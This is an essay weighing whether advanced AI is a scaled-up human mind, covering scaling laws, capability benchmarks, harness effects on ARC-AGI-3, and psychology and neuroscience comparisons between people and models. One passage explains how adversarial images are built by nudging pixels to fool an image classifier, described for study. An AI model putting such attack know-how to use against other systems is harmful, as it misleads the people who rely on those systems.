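The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's graphs, and the formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while two other methods in the original paper pointed to about 20. One of the original researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged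 errors that it should have added up. Rounding the constants for publication had made the fit even worse.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the extra loss from the model's limited size is 482.01 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478, or about 0.08. The extra loss from its limited training data is 2085.43 divided by (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658, also about 0.08. Adding both to E gives a total loss of about 1.97.

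DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used about the same compute, but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 2.00. Chinchilla performed better in practice, and by more than one might expect from the small difference in predicted loss. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. This early success of scaling research came from dividing about the same compute better between parameters and training data.

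The formula also shows how quickly returns diminish. Halving both kinds of extra loss takes roughly seven times as many parameters and seven times as many tokens, or about fifty times the compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on balancing size and data holds up well. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run.

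The formula describes only a model's error on text, and lower error doesn't mean a more human-like model. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at guessing the next token than even fairly small language models. Further scaling therefore takes models further from human performance on the one task the formula describes.

### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into their programs. This helped for a while, but simpler programs that could use more computing power eventually performed better.

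Sutton's essay argues against copying human thinking, though people sometimes cite it to support the idea that AI is a scaled-up human mind. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only general methods for finding such things out. A machine built this way might end up with human concepts or quite different ones. The essay therefore supports the growth claim but leaves the mechanism claim open.

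The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. According to the hypothesis, intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on a huge scale. A small network with little data can do well by memorising. But a network can't memorise every sum on the internet, so with enough examples, training eventually favours one that has learned to do arithmetic.

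Gwern also expected networks to become "more human-like" with scale. The argument about memorising explains why a large network would learn some general way of adding numbers, but it doesn't explain why this would be the way children learn at school. As a forecast about ability, though, the hypothesis has done very well. Gwern was writing when many researchers thought that training a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would be absurd.

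### The gains since GPT-4

Researchers at Epoch AI track progress by combining scores from many tests into one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. They assign each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This lets them compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

| Model | Released | Index score |
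|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The units are arbitrary, so Astra isn't a third more intelligent than GPT-4. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in 2026 (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so small differences between older and newer values mean little. But the rise is far too large for the change in method to explain, and it has continued. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

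The index doesn't support the one-scale claim, because it puts models on a single scale by design. It can also hide large differences between abilities, as can the general factors that researchers have found in models' scores.

### How much came from data and compute alone

Data and compute grew enormously over this period, but so did almost everything else developers were doing. Until recently, outsiders could hardly separate the effects of data and compute from the effects of the rest, because companies kept their models' losses secret. In November, OpenAI published some of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Pachocki. It covers base models, before post-training, and measures their loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural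 logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, base models' loss would have fallen by only about 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet the capabilities index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that most of the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from post-training and reasoning.

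This is probably the best public evidence against the idea that bigger pretraining runs explain everything. But it comes from one company and one kind of text, and a model may have improved a lot at law or chemistry without getting much better at predicting OpenAI's code. The faster fall in 2026 also shows that pretraining hadn't plateaued, as Raschka (2026) emphasises in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI attributes that fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Even a base model's loss therefore depends on better methods as well as more resources.

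Reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts at tasks as training data, so the supply of human text doesn't limit this kind of training. But a person or program has to score the attempts. The method has worked best in coding and mathematics, where computers can check solutions. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to confirm.

Reasoning models can do better on hard problems by writing long chains of thought, without any change to their parameters. This counts as growth through compute, but the compute helps only because developers trained the models to reason this way. Training loss does not measure this kind of improvement, as Pachocki acknowledges.

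Algorithms may be improving faster than the threefold a year that Genewein and colleagues used in their estimate of effective compute. They mention a newer estimate of sixfold. If that is right, better algorithms account for more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings.

Compute and methods are getting harder to separate because AI systems now help find the methods. METR investigated this at Anthropic and published a heavily redacted report. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A company can therefore turn compute into better algorithms by running more AI systems as researchers.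 This partly supports the growth claim, but the gain still comes from new ideas about how to build a model.

### The same model with two scores

The software around a model, which developers call a harness, also affects its performance. The harness passes the model its input, carries out its actions and determines what earlier information remains in the model's input at the next step.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

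The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
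| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, although, oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference. The model did better with the Provider Adapter without using more compute. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

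OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record became long. Sol had to work out the game again after every move, and a person who forgot their plan that often would presumably play badly too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

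A harness can't make up for a weak model, though. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly emphasizes this comparison rather than the more popular one between 7.8% and 99.9%. The better harness lets a model use abilities it already has, and OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning.

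Sutton argued, roughly, that data and compute are necessary for most of the gains in AI performance, and that the methods that matter most are those that make good use of them. This is much easier to defend than the stronger claim that data and compute alone make AI more capable, which is false if taken literally.

### Strong at proofs, weak at judgement

The best current models are extraordinarily good at some things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In late November, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check. The same newsletter, however, describes AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing.

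Operating a computer through its screen has been a weakness of AI, but it may not be one for much longer. In September, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill. Two months later, Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The two versions may differ in difficulty, and both figures come from the companies that sell the models.

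Reliability is still a problem in some office work. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts in a test using real spreadsheets and reports, and got the rest wrong at least once (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

The clearest remaining weakness is in open-ended work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results and links them to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning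 when answers can't be checked automatically.

Epoch AI got a similar result when its researchers tested whether AI could replace them. They gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the answer in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR is best known for its time horizon measure. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon requires a higher success rate, so it is shorter, often by a lot. METR's original estimates for GPT-5 in 2025 were a little over two hours at 50% and under half an hour at 80%.

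Horizons have grown very quickly since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra and similar models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked, so the figure doesn't mean that a company could hand over half of its week-long jobs.

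Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this difference matters a great deal. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds much shorter horizons in real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Naam is probably right that tidy tests exaggerate what models can do in a messy workplace. His evidence on the growth rate is less convincing, since people give models harder and vaguer jobs as the models improve. That would hold down the measured horizon even if the models were getting better at every kind of job.

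### A passing stage or a different kind of mind?

Many of AI's weaknesses have disappeared, which could support the view that its unevenness is temporary. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, and within months Astra had nearly perfect scores. In half a year, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning new games in fewer actions than AI. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels.

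The remaining weaknesses also look like a result of how developers train models. If models do worse on tasks that a computer can't mark, such as those that require judgement, a better way of marking those tasks might remove the difference.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that AI is a strange intelligence leads to the opposite forecast. Old gaps close, but new ones should keep turning up wherever people haven't yet looked, because the underlying system is unlike us. The record fits this too. Models first scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every game, and on METR's new judgement tasks they have again shown a weakness that their mathematical results did not reveal.

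Listing which gaps between AI and human performance have closed or remain open can't settle the question. Test designers look for things that models can't do, which makes models' abilities seem more uneven than they are. Developers then work on whatever the tests measure, which makes those abilities seem more even. Near-perfect scores also hide differences, since a score of 100% can't show whether a model is slightly or enormously better than people.

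A fairer comparison would test models on varied tasks that their developers hadn't seen, with new tasks each year. If unevenness is a passing stage, the gap between a model's best and worst results, measured relative to people's, should shrink as its average rises. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison for long enough to tell. The evidence so far shows that models often overcome particular weaknesses, but not that their performance becomes more even overall.

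An AI without weaknesses might still not think like a person. Failures also don't rule out humanlike thinking, because a model's harness might keep erasing its memory. Lost notes caused much of the trouble behind Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, though the scores might have seemed to show an alien inability to learn.

The records a model leaves while it works are a little more informative than its score. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it wrote down the rules of each game in its own algebraic shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With a harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs to solve mazes and predict where guards would go. Human testers did neither, but they had no notepad or code interpreter, and a programmer with both might well have done the same. Notes like these show some of the steps a model took, but not what happened inside the network between notes.

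## Experiments comparing the behaviour of people and models

Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 were hard to interpret partly because the human testers had no notepad. Psychologists can compare people and models more closely by giving both the same experiment and matching their responses one by one. If advanced AI is a human mind with more data and computing power, its responses should stay recognisably human as models grow. They could still differ from an average person's, but roughly in the way a very clever person's or an expert's do.

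### Reading times and surprisal

The longest-running comparison concerns how people read. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. After "She spread the toast with", "butter" has a low surprisal and "gravel" a high one. The loss in a scaling law is a model's average surprisal, usually calculated with natural logarithms.

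Surprisal measures how improbable a word is given the words before it. Many linguists expect it to predict reading time because readers seem to guess ahead. Someone who reads "She spread the toast with" and half-expects "butter" has done much of the processing before reaching that word, but would have to rethink the sentence if the next word were "gravel". Researchers can't measure a reader's probabilities directly, so they take them from a language model. They record how long people spend on each word, by tracking their eyes or having them press a button to reveal the next word. They first predict these times from simple facts such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and see how much the predictions improve.

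In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted people's reading times better, which was consistent with the idea that models become more human-like as they improve. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) later found the opposite trend in 17 models from three families, the largest with 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and ten who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially in names. A large model is trained on so much text that it may give a high probability to an obscure surname that would still slow a person down.

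To separate the effects of size and training, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used eight Pythia models. Their developers had trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens, in the same order, and saved copies along the way. Most of the models predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, when their size made no systematic difference. Their predictions then got worse, and by the end of training the largest models' were the worst. Two billion tokens is about 15 times as many words as a child hears by early adolescence, but Qwen3's training text was 18,000 times longer than those two billion tokens.

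*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that the effect persists when researchers filter the test stories out of the training data, which suggests that it isn't simply due to larger models having seen those stories before. In one exception, reported in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), GPT-2 Medium beat GPT-2 Small on OneStop, a newer reading dataset with more participants than the others in that study.

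A more serious challenge came from *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025). A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next, and the earlier studies had taken surprisal only from the last one. Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated it from every layer of 21 models, by skipping any later layers and converting the layer's results directly into probabilities for the next word. The layer that best fitted human data was usually not the last. When they compared the best layer of each model, larger models generally fitted human data as well as smaller ones, or better.

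Choosing the best of 64 layers gives a large model more chances to do well by luck than a small model gets from six. But in the reading data where the trend had changed most, typically about 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best last-layer result in its family, so luck can't explain much of the large models' success. Larger models still did worse, however, on one dataset in which people chose between two possible next words, and in several of the 13 languages that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested.

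The early layers of a large model tend to fit eye movements best, but they make little use of context. Their surprisal closely follows a simple count of how often one word comes after another. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) likewise found that models resembling such counts predict reading times best. People may rely on nearby words because their working memory is limited, whereas an early layer does so because the model hasn't yet combined much of the text. The early layers' good fit therefore doesn't show that a large model contains a human reader and adds something to it. Reading times may be too simple a measure to reveal much about how similar people and models are at anything harder.

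### Twenty-six million human responses

The broadest comparison so far, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), covers hundreds of experiments on subjects such as memory, gambling, moral judgement and learning from rewards. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and everything the person saw and did.

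In one experiment, people pressed one key if a compound word existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant correctly accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but wrongly rejected "seaplane". A model does well on this test if it predicts what the person did, including the mistakes. Its score for each response is the surprisal of the person's choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.22, and 50% gives 0.69.

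Binz and colleagues compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Model, compared with its base model | Average *d* | More human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) | 0.11 | Base model |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | Base model |
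| Vision (trained to handle images too) | 0.07 | Base model |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 | Base model |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 | Base model |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 | Base model |
| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | Base model |
| Centaur, on tasks it wasn't trained on | 0.28 | Centaur |

These effects are small, with most of the values in the table below the *d* of 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from a base model would beat a random score from its instruction-tuned version about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But the effect is consistent, since the base model won almost every direct comparison in all three model families tested.

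Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, and the measure penalises this heavily when a person chooses another. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers also counted how often each model's most probable answer matched the person's. The post-trained models did worse on that too, so overconfidence can't be the only reason. Describing the participant to the model, including age, nationality and any clinical diagnosis, made almost no difference (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02).

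Qwen's base models have become better at predicting people with each generation. This is the best evidence here that models grow more human-like as they improve, though Qwen's developers changed their methods and training text between generations as well as the amounts of data and compute. Predicting people also isn't quite the same as resembling them. An experienced nursery teacher can predict what a three-year-old will do without thinking like a three-year-old. A transcript also gives the model everything the person did earlier in the session, so a better model may just pick up that person's habits faster.

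Post-training makes models behave less like people, but some of that change may only mean that they make fewer mistakes. The gap is largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. In reasoning, developers reward correct answers and people often give wrong ones, so a model can become less like a typical person in the way a student of logic does. That explanation works less well for some of the language tasks, such as rating how similar two words are, because they have no correct answer.

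Post-training can make models more human-like. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it predicted people better than its base model, with an average *d* of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. Its developers trained it to match people, whereas companies train their models to be useful. Human-likeness at this level therefore seems to depend on what developers train for, not just on how much data and compute they use.

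### People who hold grudges

Games show more clearly where post-trained models make mistakes. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, a seller knows whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to decide whether to believe the message. Over 20 rounds, the buyer may come to trust the seller or start ignoring the messages.

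The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions than the post-trained model's did in 213 comparisons, and worse in 22. The base models' advantage grew with model size. In bargaining games, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

The result reversed when people had no earlier rounds to react to. Post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and selling games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people ought to behave. People facing a stranger for the first time often do roughly what a textbook recommends, but after a few rounds they retaliate, bluff and bear grudges.

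This seems plausible, and it rules out the simpler idea that post-training just damages a model's knowledge of people. But all 120 pairs were open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their best systems. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on those systems.

### Biases that came and went

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people check their first intuition. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists also use semantic illusions, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People often answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

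Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave models tests of both kinds. GPT-3 made errors that closely resembled people's, but ChatGPT largely avoided them. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, report the same of GPT-4 and call the newer models' behaviour "hyperrational". *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the earlier errors on classic tests. Those tests and their answers are widely available online, so good results on them are weak evidence of careful thinking.

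Other biases have been more persistent. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found responses consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. These figures are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random between two options would give the biased one half the time. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) notes that two reasoning models in that study were less affected by framing, where a choice changes with the wording of the options (for example, "90% survive" or "10% die"). The two models showed no comparable improvement on the other biases.

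Post-training can also add biases. Shapira and colleagues cite a study in which instruction tuning produced some biases that the base models lacked. So models don't simply progress from human-like errors to pure reason as they develop.

Even if these errors disappeared completely, that would fit quite well with the view that advanced AI is a scaled-up human mind. A person with more time and a pencil also gets the ball's price right in the bat-and-ball problem, and a human mind with more computing power presumably would too. GPT-3's errors also don't show that it had human intuitions. "Ten cents" is a likely continuation of a sentence about $1.10 and a dollar, whether or not anything like a hasty judgement produced it.

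### Choosing the odd one out

Tasks without right answers avoid this problem, because a model can't differ from people just by being correct. In a common one, people see three objects, such as a hammer, a spoon and a kitten, and choose the one least like the others. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 453,642 such choices. Random guessing would match a third of them. Even the best possible predictor would match only about 69%, because people often disagree with one another.

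| Qwen3-VL model | Answering at once | After reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 41.5% | 53.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| 30 billion parameters | 37.1% | 55.4% |

When the three models answered immediately, the larger ones agreed with people less, and the largest was barely better than guessing. Reasoning helped all three, and helped the largest most, but there was no steady increase with size. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the largest uses only part of its network for each token. But E and colleagues cite earlier research on image models in which size made essentially no difference to agreement with people, while the training data and objective mattered much more. Centaur, which works with text, scored 52.0%, so training on other psychology experiments didn't give it an obvious advantage here.

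E and colleagues wanted a model to make the same choices as people, and for the same reasons. They started from 66 properties, such as being metallic, that researchers had derived from 4.7 million earlier choices. For each set of three objects, they removed one property at a time from a statistical model of people's choices and noted which removal changed its prediction most. A language model then turned that property into a written explanation, and they trained Qwen3-VL on both the explanations and the choices. The model's agreement with people rose to between 56% and 57%.

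Telling the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which property mattered lowered its score from 53.4% to 49.0%. A person who learned that "metallic" was the property that mattered would probably find the task easier. Training the model worked better, but it doesn't show that the model now chooses for the same reasons people do. No participant gave those explanations, and a model can learn to write a plausible reason without using it to decide.

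### Mistakes people wouldn't make

The differences so far are mostly of degree, but models also make errors that seem foreign to us. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* describes earlier research in which many of the models' wrong answers on bias tests weren't the tempting ones people give. Some models reasoned correctly but stated the wrong result, and others reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

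The best-known examples are adversarial images, which someone has altered to make an image-recognition model misclassify them. Starting with a photograph of a panda, an attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the probability the model gives to a wrong label, such as "gibbon". The attacker then changes all the pixels at once, each in the direction that raises that probability. Each change is too small for a person to notice, but together they can make the model give "gibbon" a probability close to 100%.

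In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples fool models by changing patterns that are useful for classifying images, rather than the meaningless quirks many researchers had suspected. They altered a large set of images so that a model misclassified each one, then relabelled the images to match the mistakes. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. A new model trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

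The new model could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, because the visible content of the pictures didn't match the labels. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people can't see but that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs. Training a model to get as many labels right as possible does nothing to stop it from using such patterns.

This is strong evidence against the mechanism claim for those image classifiers, which matched human answers by using information that humans don't use. It is weaker evidence about today's language models, which are trained differently and do different tasks. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarial changes designed to fool several models at once also made people err more often when they saw each picture for only a fraction of a second. An attacker can calculate, pixel by pixel, the most harmful change for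 a model, but nobody can do this for a human brain, so we don't know how badly the same method would fool us.

### When a comparison is fair

People and models may score differently because of how they were tested rather than because their abilities differ. In one study of sentences with clauses nested inside each other, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, which the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better.

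The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use this case to illustrate what they call auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability in question. They describe three other things that can cause the failure:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Asked which of two sentences is grammatical, a model may answer wrongly even though it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.
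- The model may have too little computation available. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence with "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but correctly preferred "glow sticks" after more.
- Two processes inside the model may interfere. A small network can learn a general method for a kind of arithmetic while answers it memorised earlier still spoil its results.

People also benefit from a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Individual people get only about nine in ten of BLiMP's grammar questions right, but few would conclude that they don't know the grammar of their own language. Critics who treat a model's errors as proof of ignorance should apply the same standard to people.

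These excuses can go too far, because if every failure might be due to an unsuitable test, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this problem by treating the cause of a failure as something to investigate, and they accept that success can be misleading too. A good explanation should also lead to a prediction. Lampinen's explanation was that context was missing, which predicts that supplying it would raise the scores.

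They also object to mechanistic chauvinism, which means refusing to credit a model with an ability because it doesn't work as we do. They argue that a network with a reliable general method for adding numbers can add, even if no person uses that method. This is reasonable, but the mechanism claim is about whether the network adds as a human does, not whether it can add.

Shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared method than shared successes. Two pupils can both get 85 for 38 + 47, even if one adds the columns and carries the one while the other adds 40 to 47 and takes away two. A teacher could learn more about their methods from their mistakes, since forgetting to carry gives 75 and forgetting to take away two gives 87.

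A pupil who copies another's wrong answer makes the same mistake without doing the sum. Language models can likewise repeat human errors without reasoning as people do, because their training text is full of people's mistakes, and Centaur's developers trained it directly on people's choices. Human-like errors would be much stronger evidence of human-like reasoning in a machine that had never seen anything a human wrote. Finding out whether a language model reaches its answers the way people do requires examining the calculations inside it.

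## Studies comparing the inner workings of brains and models

Researchers can record every number that a neural network calculates, which makes it far easier to examine than a brain. Comparing the two is harder because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so most researchers use the network's activity to predict the brain's.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

In a typical study, people listen to stories in an fMRI scanner, which detects changes in blood flow. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and measures each one about every two seconds. The researchers run a transcript of the stories through a language model and record one layer's activity for each word, as a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of those numbers that best reproduces its activity, allowing for the few seconds that blood flow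 takes to respond. They then predict the voxel's activity during a story they hadn't used to find the weights. The correlation between the prediction and the recording is the model's brain score. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, and 22 of them used this method.

Raw scores are low because scans are noisy, so researchers often divide them by an estimate of the best possible score, usually based on how well other people's scans predict the same voxel. Suppose other people's scans predict a voxel with a correlation of 0.20 and the model predicts it with 0.18. The normalised score is 0.9, which means that the model predicts the voxel nearly as well as other people's scans do. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the voxel's signal, so the score doesn't mean that the model explains 90% of it.

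### Bigger models and listening brains

In several of the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, larger language models had higher brain scores. In one, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about the same amount. These results may not mean that models become more human-like as they grow, because a larger model also produces a longer list of numbers for each word, which gives the prediction formula more to work with. López-Cardona and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues allowed for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same shape, the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed.

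*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models predict brain activity better only up to a fairly small size. The study used brain recordings of nine people listening to eleven stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, and base models from three families with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 3 billion parameters had a normalised prediction score of 0.92. The 14-billion model had the same average score, and the 1.5-billion model scored 0.07 lower. The other two families showed the same pattern, and so did Qwen2.5 when the same nine people read the stories instead.

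The study's design may partly explain this plateau. A score of 0.92 is close to the estimated maximum, so a better model could hardly improve on it. The researchers also let the models see at most 20 earlier words, which would have hidden any advantage a large model has in following a whole story. They tested no models above 14 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better or worse.

Oota and colleagues also found that a model can have a high brain score without good language skills, and vice versa. Some compression methods made models worse at tests of grammar and discourse but hardly changed their brain scores. Removing the weakest half of the connections in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its brain score only from 0.92 to 0.91. The smallest models held up on the language tests but matched the brain noticeably less well.

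Extra training text doesn't seem to matter much either. The review describes work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears, matched brains almost as well as models trained on billions. If that is right, these brain scores don't measure most of what models learn from the additional text.

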